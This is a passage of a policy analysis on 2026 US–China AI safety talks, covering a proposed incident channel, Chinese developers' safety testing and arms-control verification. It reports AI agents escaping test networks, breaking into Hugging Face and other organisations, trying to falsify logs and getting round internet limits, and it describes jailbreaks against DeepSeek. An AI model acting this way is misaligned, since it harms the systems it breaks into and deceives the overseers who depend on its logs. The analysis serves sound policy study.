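Bessent described the purpose of the talks more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, he said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. The Straits Times quotes him as also expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would show each government part of the other's safety effort, which brings his statement closer to Sheehan's proposal than any other public statement by an American official in this period.

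Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main source for what they agreed about military AI is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, in which his wording shifted. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean news site AsiaOne, he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

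These are very different commitments. The first would cover a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, which has to fire faster than a person can react. The last would allow an AI system to pick thousands of targets once a commander had approved the operation.

China's account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said that Xi had called on the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That phrase could refer to weapons, to a system that escapes its developer's control, or to both. Xi's remark is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it.

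The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement but is weaker in form, because officials put only the Lima statement in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that nobody had worked out concrete cases of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The two governments could work through such cases in a dialogue, and each would learn from the other's answers which decisions the other meant to leave to people.

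### The round due on 27 November

The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had formally confirmed a round of talks for 27 November. They were preparing it under the trade mechanism and had been meeting in person and online to work out the agenda, participants and subjects. VOA had expected the talks around the time of the APEC summit, and on 24 November Caixin said only that they were set for November.

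As of 4 December, there was no public report that the round had taken place, been postponed or produced anything. The silence is a little surprising, because the Chinese Commerce Ministry had just publicised a much less prominent meeting. American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced the talks a day later, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

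The AI round may have taken place without publicity, which would make it easier to discuss accidents frankly. Or it may have been postponed towards mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether they have shared any information about how they test models.

### What the incident channel still needs

The presidents agreed to have a channel, but the public accounts do not include what the two sides would communicate through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA what was missing.

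- **Reporting duties at home.** A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so both would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents.
- **A threshold.** The two sides would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
- **Staff.** Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical people, who could work in an existing safety institute or a new regulator.
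- **Protection for sensitive details.** He thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect such information.

China's rules already require some incident reporting. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither was designed to warn a foreign government, and 15 days is far too long for that. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November resembles Triolo's but adds a deadline for notification and consequences for a government that fails to notify. Imposing consequences is ambitious because the rival would have to discover the concealed incident, and the two governments would have to agree on who was to blame, which they never managed over commercial hacking.

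Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government will not report an attack of its own, though it might warn its rival about criminals or terrorists.

### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, gives the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The details below are invented to show where each missing part would matter.

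On a Friday evening in California, a company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The agent gets out of its test network and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is already Saturday morning. Patient records become unavailable and surgeons postpone operations.

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a hospital in Chengdu see an intrusion from American addresses and call the authorities. Chinese officials have to decide whether the United States is attacking them. The White House knows nothing yet, and the company whose AI system is responsible may not either. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reporting duty would not have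 helped during that week. The country that suffers the damage will often know first, so the channel between the two governments needs to carry questions as well as warnings. In the hospital case, Beijing would ask Washington whether it knows of an American system active in Chengdu.

The question has to reach someone who can act on it late on a Friday night, knows which companies to call, and can read a list of network addresses. Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch reached the Russian government but not the radar crews, and a message that got no further than a duty officer in Washington would be equally useless.

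An AI incident that stopped a hospital from operating would meet almost any threshold for a warning. It is harder to decide whether to report an agent that has left its test network but has not yet done any harm. A warning would help most at that point, but a rule that covered every escape would require companies to report many trivial ones, and Beijing would learn how often American safeguards fail. Governments will be tempted to set the threshold high, but the channel would then carry fewer warnings and be less useful.

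Suppose the company finds the agent on Saturday. Washington tells Beijing it was an accident, and Beijing wants evidence. The company's logs might provide some, but they would also show how it tests models and how the agent got out. VOA notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify logs, so the company's logs might not be reliable either. Washington could reveal less by sending the addresses the agent is using and the minute the company will switch it off. If the intrusion stops at that minute, Chinese officials will know the Americans have found the right system.

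They still won't know that the break-in was unintended, because a deliberate attacker could also stop on schedule. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other of this. Experience with the channel might help, because a government that had promptly reported several smaller, embarrassing accidents would be easier to believe about a large one.

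If the countries are reversed, the agent might run on a Chinese open-weight model. Someone in a third country could have downloaded the model, and Beijing could truthfully answer that it didn't know who was running the agent and couldn't switch it off. The channel would keep Washington from blaming the wrong government, but it would not restore the hospital's records.

If used regularly, the channel could also give each government some visibility into the other's safety efforts. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notifications there is no record of cases to show how the risks are changing. Each report would describe a safeguard that failed and what the developer did next, which is better evidence of safety effort than a speech. But the governments would have to report even when they would rather not. The militaries' experience suggests that even the preparations may be slow. According to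 The Korea Times, in November they were still finishing a memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing had announced in September, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

### Unofficial dialogues and Kimmel's poll

Experts from the two countries kept meeting even though their governments did not. Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, US and Chinese officials in Geneva could not agree on a joint statement. The scientists had shown that specialists in both countries shared some fears, but they could not make their governments discuss those fears.

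Kimmel asked two groups what an official dialogue could achieve. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six took part in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value (how far cooperation would reduce serious risks) and feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress).

Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything and considered the topics more urgent.

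When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, four topics came out ahead:

- the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three mostly concern what a third party might do with a model. They are good subjects for a first meeting because the governments can discuss them without either admitting that it is careless. They are less useful for testing Sheehan's idea, which concerns each government's suspicion that the other is cutting corners in the race, because the two could talk frankly about terrorists without becoming less suspicious of each other.

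The poll is small, and Kimmel recruited the participants through his professional connections and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3, so small differences between topics mean little. The former officials were all American, and their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. A matching poll of retired Chinese negotiators would be at least as informative. Kimmel also wrote before the September summit, when it was still uncertain whether the new dialogue would meet.

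The gap between the groups is probably real, because it appears on nearly every topic, but it does not show which group is right. Former officials remember the dialogues China suspended and the agreements it broke. Track II organisers talk to the Chinese who are most interested in AI safety, and they would be unlikely to keep organising meetings if they thought official progress impossible. The former officials' caution looks justified so far, because the two governments have produced one statement on nuclear weapons and little else in writing since 2024.

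### What the talks are for

People who favour dialogue disagree about what it should produce, though many want information. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Sisson thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system, which is nearly the same as Sheehan's "safety in parallel". McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

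Others want the governments to limit what they do. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of advanced models by 2029. He thinks Beijing might see such a deal as a covert way to contain China and is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. He also thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity with the United States so that it won't have to negotiate from a weaker position, and he expects it to approach AI the same way. If he is right, proposing limits too early could make it harder to exchange information, because Chinese officials would suspect that every question was preparation for a demand.

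A third possible subject is the pace of development. In September the heads of American AI companies called for slower development and for the two countries to coordinate safety standards. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry also dismissed the idea and warned against "spreading panic", according to 凤凰网.

That agreement limits what to expect from the talks. Neither government entered them to slow down AI development, so if seeing what the other side fears has an effect, it will probably first change how carefully developers test their models and only later, if ever, how fast they build them. Better testing alone would still partly ease the race.

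Kimmel raises the possibility that both governments might want to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to announce at a summit, makes each side look responsible, and can delay binding rules. The evidence up to December does not rule this out. Bessent did promise an exchange of testing practices, which a government that wanted only the appearance of dialogue would have had little reason to do, but the promise will be stronger evidence once there is some sign that the exchange has happened.

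### Safety inside the trade talks

Nearly every adviser who discussed the format wanted to keep AI safety separate from trade and chips. Sheehan and Thorbecke feared that governments would treat safety as a concession. Singer would reject any deal that trades chips for safety, as he says the United States did in 2024. Kimmel wants disputes over export controls to stay in the economic channels, which already handle them. But in September the governments put AI safety into the economic channel too.

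Both governments had practical reasons to discuss AI through the trade talks. An American official told Axios that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were the main people responsible for China, so it made sense for the Treasury to lead. Bessent had also worked on AI policy, and many companies trusted him. He Lifeng is a vice premier, far senior to the Foreign Ministry department that led for China in Geneva. The trade mechanism had met seven times before it took up AI. The Geneva dialogue was devoted to AI and had American specialists, but a separate dialogue is no use unless at least one leader cares enough to keep it going, and this one never met again.

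The trade format also has drawbacks. Talks that cover tariffs and rare earths in the same few hours leave little time for the detailed questions that would show whether the other side understands a danger. The same officials also have to handle disputes over technology. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry protested against American limits on renting computing power abroad and against Treasury sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up, 聯合新聞網 reported. Bessent's department is therefore asking Chinese officials to discuss their AI companies' safety practices while punishing one of those companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Chinese officials might reasonably worry about who would see their answers and how they would be used.

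There is no public sign so far that either side has offered safety work in return for concessions on chips or tariffs. The United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November, but the presidents still discussed human control of AI three days later, and the farm talks went ahead the following week. The effect of the chip rules on the AI dialogue is harder to judge because no one has reported what happened on 27 November.

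The governments could improve their AI talks while keeping the political weight of the trade channel. Their Board of Trade has a working group on agriculture, where officials discuss farm products and market access. A similar group on AI testing could report to Bessent and He but meet on different days from the tariff negotiators. It would include specialists from both countries and have no authority to bargain. Kimmel recommends a working group of this kind, starting with one or two narrow subjects.

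## What each side now believes, and whether it drives decisions

As far as outsiders can tell, the two governments have learned very little from the official talks, so their beliefs about each other come mostly from companies, published tests, intelligence and the press. Sheehan's argument holds only if those beliefs are more alarming than the facts justify, since otherwise better information wouldn't reassure either side. The beliefs must also affect what governments and companies do.

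### Is China racing to build AGI?

Many people in Washington believe China is trying to build AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this fear to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some of Biden's officials came to think that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

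Chinese plans offer little evidence for this belief. The AI+ Initiative, the country's broadest AI strategy, is a plan to spread AI through industry, with no mention of AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to explore paths to general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a leading developer now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

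But a government could leave AGI out of an economic plan and pursue it elsewhere, and low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips, which US export controls are meant to cause. Chinese developers also talk about AGI more than their government does. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently discussed it in public. She also describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American systems. So the United States has a close rival, whether or not Beijing planned one.

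Correcting the belief that Beijing is pursuing AGI would also matter less now than under Biden. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. China is a serious competitor by that definition, because it wants AI in every industry and its cheap models are popular abroad. An official who shares Sacks's definition would therefore not be reassured to learn that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI.

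### How careful are Chinese developers?

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. Evidence of the weakness also comes from outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a user could defeat DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI.

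Knight and Singer do not conclude that China ignores the danger. Chinese regulators long worried mainly about politically sensitive answers from AI, but their concerns have widened. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. That September the authorities warned in a new safety framework that AI could make weapons easier to develop and might copy itself beyond human control. The framework is stronger on dangers than on remedies. To address the misuse of open models, it proposes only better assessment of security flaws, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds unsatisfying.

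Concordia AI's July 2026 annual report supports the view that concern is growing. According to Thorbecke's account of the report, the number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. That measures researchers' interest, and the papers may not have affected any product. The report also found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results, which is more direct evidence of what developers do.

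A later count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis looks much worse. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the models had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

The two counts are compatible. A company needs only one release in a year to pass Concordia's test, while SemiAnalysis counted every model, probably including many minor versions and some from before such testing was common. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published safety reports for some major launches but have also released many smaller models. Chinese companies may also have run tests they never published.

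Grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, need to be read with similar care. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) failed DeepSeek and Zhipu, but cautioned that it was scoring self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that China already had rules for AI. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or France's Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The industry as a whole scored worst on preventing existential disasters.

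China's AI rules do less to address the risks than its caution suggests. SemiAnalysis points out that the binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities.

Much else is not public. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that a 2025 Chinese regulation requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai posted a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. In their technical papers, Chinese developers describe AI agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none has disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

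American officials who believe that China does nothing about safety are therefore wrong, though its released models do seem to have weaker safeguards, as some officials believe. More information would reassure officials that Beijing pays attention to safety, but it might also confirm their concerns about DeepSeek's safeguards. The Chinese government probably also holds test results and incident reports that no outsider has seen, so Sheehan is right that facts are lacking on this subject.

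### What Beijing fears

In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping devoted one of four parts to safety. Xiao quotes him calling for laws and for early warning and emergency response systems. Thorbecke notes that he also used the speech to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint that the US invokes security to justify its export controls.

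Much of the Chinese state press was suspicious when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September calling on American laboratories to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Global Times saw a hidden agenda in it, and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Sam Bresnick writes in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that Beijing suspects Americans talk about safety as a way to keep China in second place.

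What Americans say gives the suspicion a good deal of support. Amodei's essay combined pacing with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure" on export controls. Both men may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still want China to stay behind. A Chinese official who reads them that way has understood them correctly, so better information cannot remove that belief.

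Beijing can already see American safety work, because the leading American companies publish long reports on how they test their models and Chinese specialists read them. Beijing remains suspicious, probably because its suspicion is about what Americans intend, not how carefully they test. If so, a dialogue about testing would help Washington more than Beijing.

Other Chinese fears may not match the American ones. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which relays a Newsweek report, he put political security first, because hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. The other five were attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying, limits on technology exports, threats to social control and the use of AI in war. Most of these are things foreigners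 might do to China. Schaefer says the essay also touched on existential risk. Even so, an American delegation hoping to discuss AI escaping human control with Chen's ministry might hear mostly about subversion.

Other parts of the state pay more attention to loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank had earlier rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, *AI Safety in China* was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

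Xiao, of Tsinghua University, criticizes Washington for asking to discuss shared dangers while adding sanctions, and Beijing for never saying publicly what it wants from the talks. She also lists accusations the two sides have made against each other. American officials have restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on security grounds. A Chinese state database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. She advised both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The new American chip rules came eleven days before the round of talks due on 27 November.

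### Public words and private views

All these statements were made with an audience in mind. Chinese scientists and companies work under a party that treats AI as a source of national strength, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that this limits what they can do, whatever they think. An American interviewed by The Wire China recalls a dinner in Beijing at which a university president who advised the government on AI seemed to take safety seriously. Accounts like this are useful but rare, and the people who dine with visiting Americans are not typical.

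Counting safety researchers or institutes can also understate how much people in China worry about AI. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work there is held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of interest. Charities must register with the state and work under party leadership, and people in Beijing who worry about AI usually have to find other jobs.

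American companies have had reason to exaggerate the threat from China. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Government statements have shifted. Before the Beijing summit in May, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November he was promising to exchange testing practices with China. He may have changed his mind or been speaking to different audiences.

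Each side also distrusts the other's reasons for talking. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an American analyst says that Beijing used the earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She would judge the new talks by whether China sends technical experts. Chinese officials who expect the United States to try to contain China worry that a technical expert might tell the Americans too much.

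### DeepSeek and Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day and astonished the American industry. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

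That complaint fits Sheehan's argument closely, since it assumes that the rival will not bother with safety. It was at best half true, because China had required companies to test and register public chatbots since 2023, although mostly to control political content. But this belief did not cause Trump to revoke the order. He had promised during his campaign to repeal it, and he did so before anyone in Washington had had time to absorb R1, which Sacks later cited as evidence.

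R1 may have had more influence on what came next. It strengthened calls for deregulation, and in July the administration published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan appeared. One Chinese participant told her that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it is rare direct testimony that one government's rhetoric weakened the case for caution in the other country.

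The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that after the success of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese government relied more heavily on AI for economic growth and also began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in the same period, one of China's seven top officials warned at Davos against unrestrained AI competition. A country with more advanced models has more to fear from them, and it may also be more confident that discussing the risks will not hold it back.

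### Mythos and the return to talks

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from the public because hackers could have exploited it. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the model put AI safety back on the US–China agenda. A leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos as a reason to cooperate. In June, Xiao writes, Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that encouraged tests of advanced models, even though his administration had come to office opposing such measures.

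A demonstration of danger seems to have moved both governments. Neither had learned much about the other's precautions. But the timing is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because Trump's visit to Beijing was planned before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the presidents needed things to agree on.

Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*, so by his account this belief about China did matter. If Chinese companies caught up, the administration might lose interest in talking just when both countries had equally dangerous systems. ASPI mentions estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months away from a model like Mythos.

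### When the companies paused

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Few documents tie a developer's caution so openly to its rivals. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are also American, and the rule depends on how advanced a competitor is, so learning that the competitor is careful would not meet its condition.

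Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless both stopped some of their work that summer. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

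No Chinese company had promised to do the same. The American companies stopped because their own systems had misbehaved and because they had to consider regulators, customers and possible lawsuits. These decisions are good evidence that a developer can hold back for a while without reassurance about Beijing.

They are weaker evidence about longer pauses, which would require far greater sacrifices. OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for voluntary slowdowns until developers had agreed on shared safety standards, so he apparently expected lasting restraint to depend on what others did. The companies may also have felt able to stop because they thought Chinese rivals were months behind. It is unclear from the public accounts whether they considered this.

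### Two accurate refusals

The Trump administration rejected Amodei's proposal. According to Schaefer, it said the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not slowing down. Beijing also refused, so each government could now accurately cite the other's refusal.

This counts against the idea that ignorance drives the race. In the assurance game, a government that correctly expects its rival to race will race as well. Talks might instead correct a government's mistaken belief about how its rival would respond to a slowdown. Neither government has said how it would respond, and they may not know.

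Trump's other remarks suggest that reassurance would not be enough for him. After the September summit, CBS News reported, he told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because a country that is leading does not share. He put the American lead at a year or more. With a lead that long, the United States could pause for three months and still be well ahead, so fear of being overtaken can't fully explain his refusal. He seems to value the size of the lead for its own sake, which brings his payoffs closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

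### Chips before Shenzhen

American chip policy changed direction within six months. Shortly before the May summit, the US government allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, although none had shipped by then, according to The Next Web. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the government tightened access again.

No known news about Chinese safety practices explains either move. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes an administration divided over China, in which the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the new limits while Trump seemed to want American companies to keep selling less advanced chips. Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, were also expected to press for stricter controls. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models after the summit, but a well-tested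 Chinese model would be at least as useful to China's armed forces as a badly tested one. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the two governments bargain over tariffs but not over AI because both believe AI capability decides their relative power.

Beijing's response offers some evidence that seeing divisions within the other government can encourage restraint. The Straits Times article says Chinese officials blamed the limits on a faction in Washington, which gave Xi a reason to protect his relationship with Trump. He met Trump at the airport and avoided an open quarrel, though his Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. If he had seen the limits as the settled decision of a united government, he might have retaliated at once. But he also had a trade truce to protect, which could also explain his restraint.

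### Profit, power and domestic rules

Many of these decisions are easier to explain by money and power than by ignorance of Beijing's views. The companies want revenue, and several hope to go public. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a volume of input that cost $5 with one of OpenAI's models. Low Chinese prices put pressure on American companies, and learning that Chinese regulators fear a loss of control would not relieve it.

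Reactions to Amodei's proposal partly reflected commercial interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted it, as did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when everyone hurries. Military demand adds to the pressure to move fast. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive warned that America had to dominate AI before China did.

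The reply is that companies need other people's permission to move fast, and they cite China when they ask for it. Zuckerberg did this in the Senate in 2018 when discussing facial recognition. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. A campaign fund backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China. Even if a lobbyist doesn't believe the argument, a senator might, and that senator would vote differently on learning that China also tests and regulates its models.

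The effect would depend on which version of the argument the senator has heard. Evidence of Chinese caution can weaken the factual claim that China will not regulate, but no amount of it would weaken the argument that America must stay ahead. An opponent of regulation who could no longer make the first argument could switch to the second, much as the US Air Force found new reasons for its missiles once the missile gap had closed. The opponent could also say, with some justification, that much of what China calls safety is censorship.

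No observer can yet say how many officials hold each view. People often decide first and choose their stated reasons afterward, as Sacks did with DeepSeek, and a document that doesn't mention China may still have been written with China in mind. Above all, no senior official in either country has had solid grounds to believe the other side is being careful, so the past two years don't show how a government behaves when it is reassured.

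California provides a small test of how much the China argument influences lawmakers. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his published reasons were mainly about its focus on the largest models. A year later he signed a law that makes large developers report critical safety incidents. By then DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look more serious, a Meta-funded group was running advertisements about the race with China, and nobody had reassured him about Beijing. His decision to sign probably had more to do with the later law demanding less of companies than with any belief about China.

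## What could be disclosed about AI, and what could be checked

Washington and Beijing could each better judge how careful the other is, but only if they shared information, some of which would also help a rival compete or attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this dilemma is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons.

### When openness is too dangerous

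The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals that are both arming could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

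In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would not gain by breaking the agreement and attacking or arming (the security requirement). When outside surveillance is too weak to deter cheating, the two states need inspections. They cannot reach an agreement if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

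If we ignore the discount for later payoffs, monitoring deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one attempt at secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor catches an attempt that hasn't succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, G is the gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of an attempt. The left side is what a country that cheats can expect to lose, because the reward ends if the monitor catches the attempt or the weapons appear.

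As an example with invented values, let S be 2, G be 10 and k be 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must catch at least 87.5% of them. If inspections that catch more than half would reveal too much, the two states can agree in the first case but not in the second. A capability that a cheat can build quickly is therefore much harder to limit, which is a problem for agreements on AI.

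Inspections can reveal military secrets as well as cheating. If they revealed only cheating, some level of monitoring would be enough to support an agreement, however tempting the weapon. States can also do without inspections if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards. They never limited aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its software can switch purposes faster than any aircraft factory could.

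Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a case where inspections were both necessary and dangerous. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not verify this from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war and concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

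To be convincing, inspections in Iraq had to cover Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam as well as concealing the weapons programmes. Washington was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's officials obstructed inspections mostly at these sites. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

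Some American analysts had pointed out that Saddam might fear for his regime. Their superiors would have had less reason to treat each refusal as evidence of a weapons programme if they had taken this seriously. Knowing what a rival feared might therefore have weakened the argument for war. That knowledge would not have made the inspections safer for Saddam, though, and the Americans were right that he wanted to keep his options open.

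Sheehan's talks would not impose any limits, so they need less transparency than a treaty. A government that only wants to better estimate how cautious its rival is can learn from partial answers. The security requirement still applies, because officials who explain their safeguards may also reveal how to get around them.

### A ladder of disclosures

The kinds of disclosure in this table run roughly from what governments already publish to what they guard most closely.

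| Disclosure | What the rival learns | What could leak | Whether the rival can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
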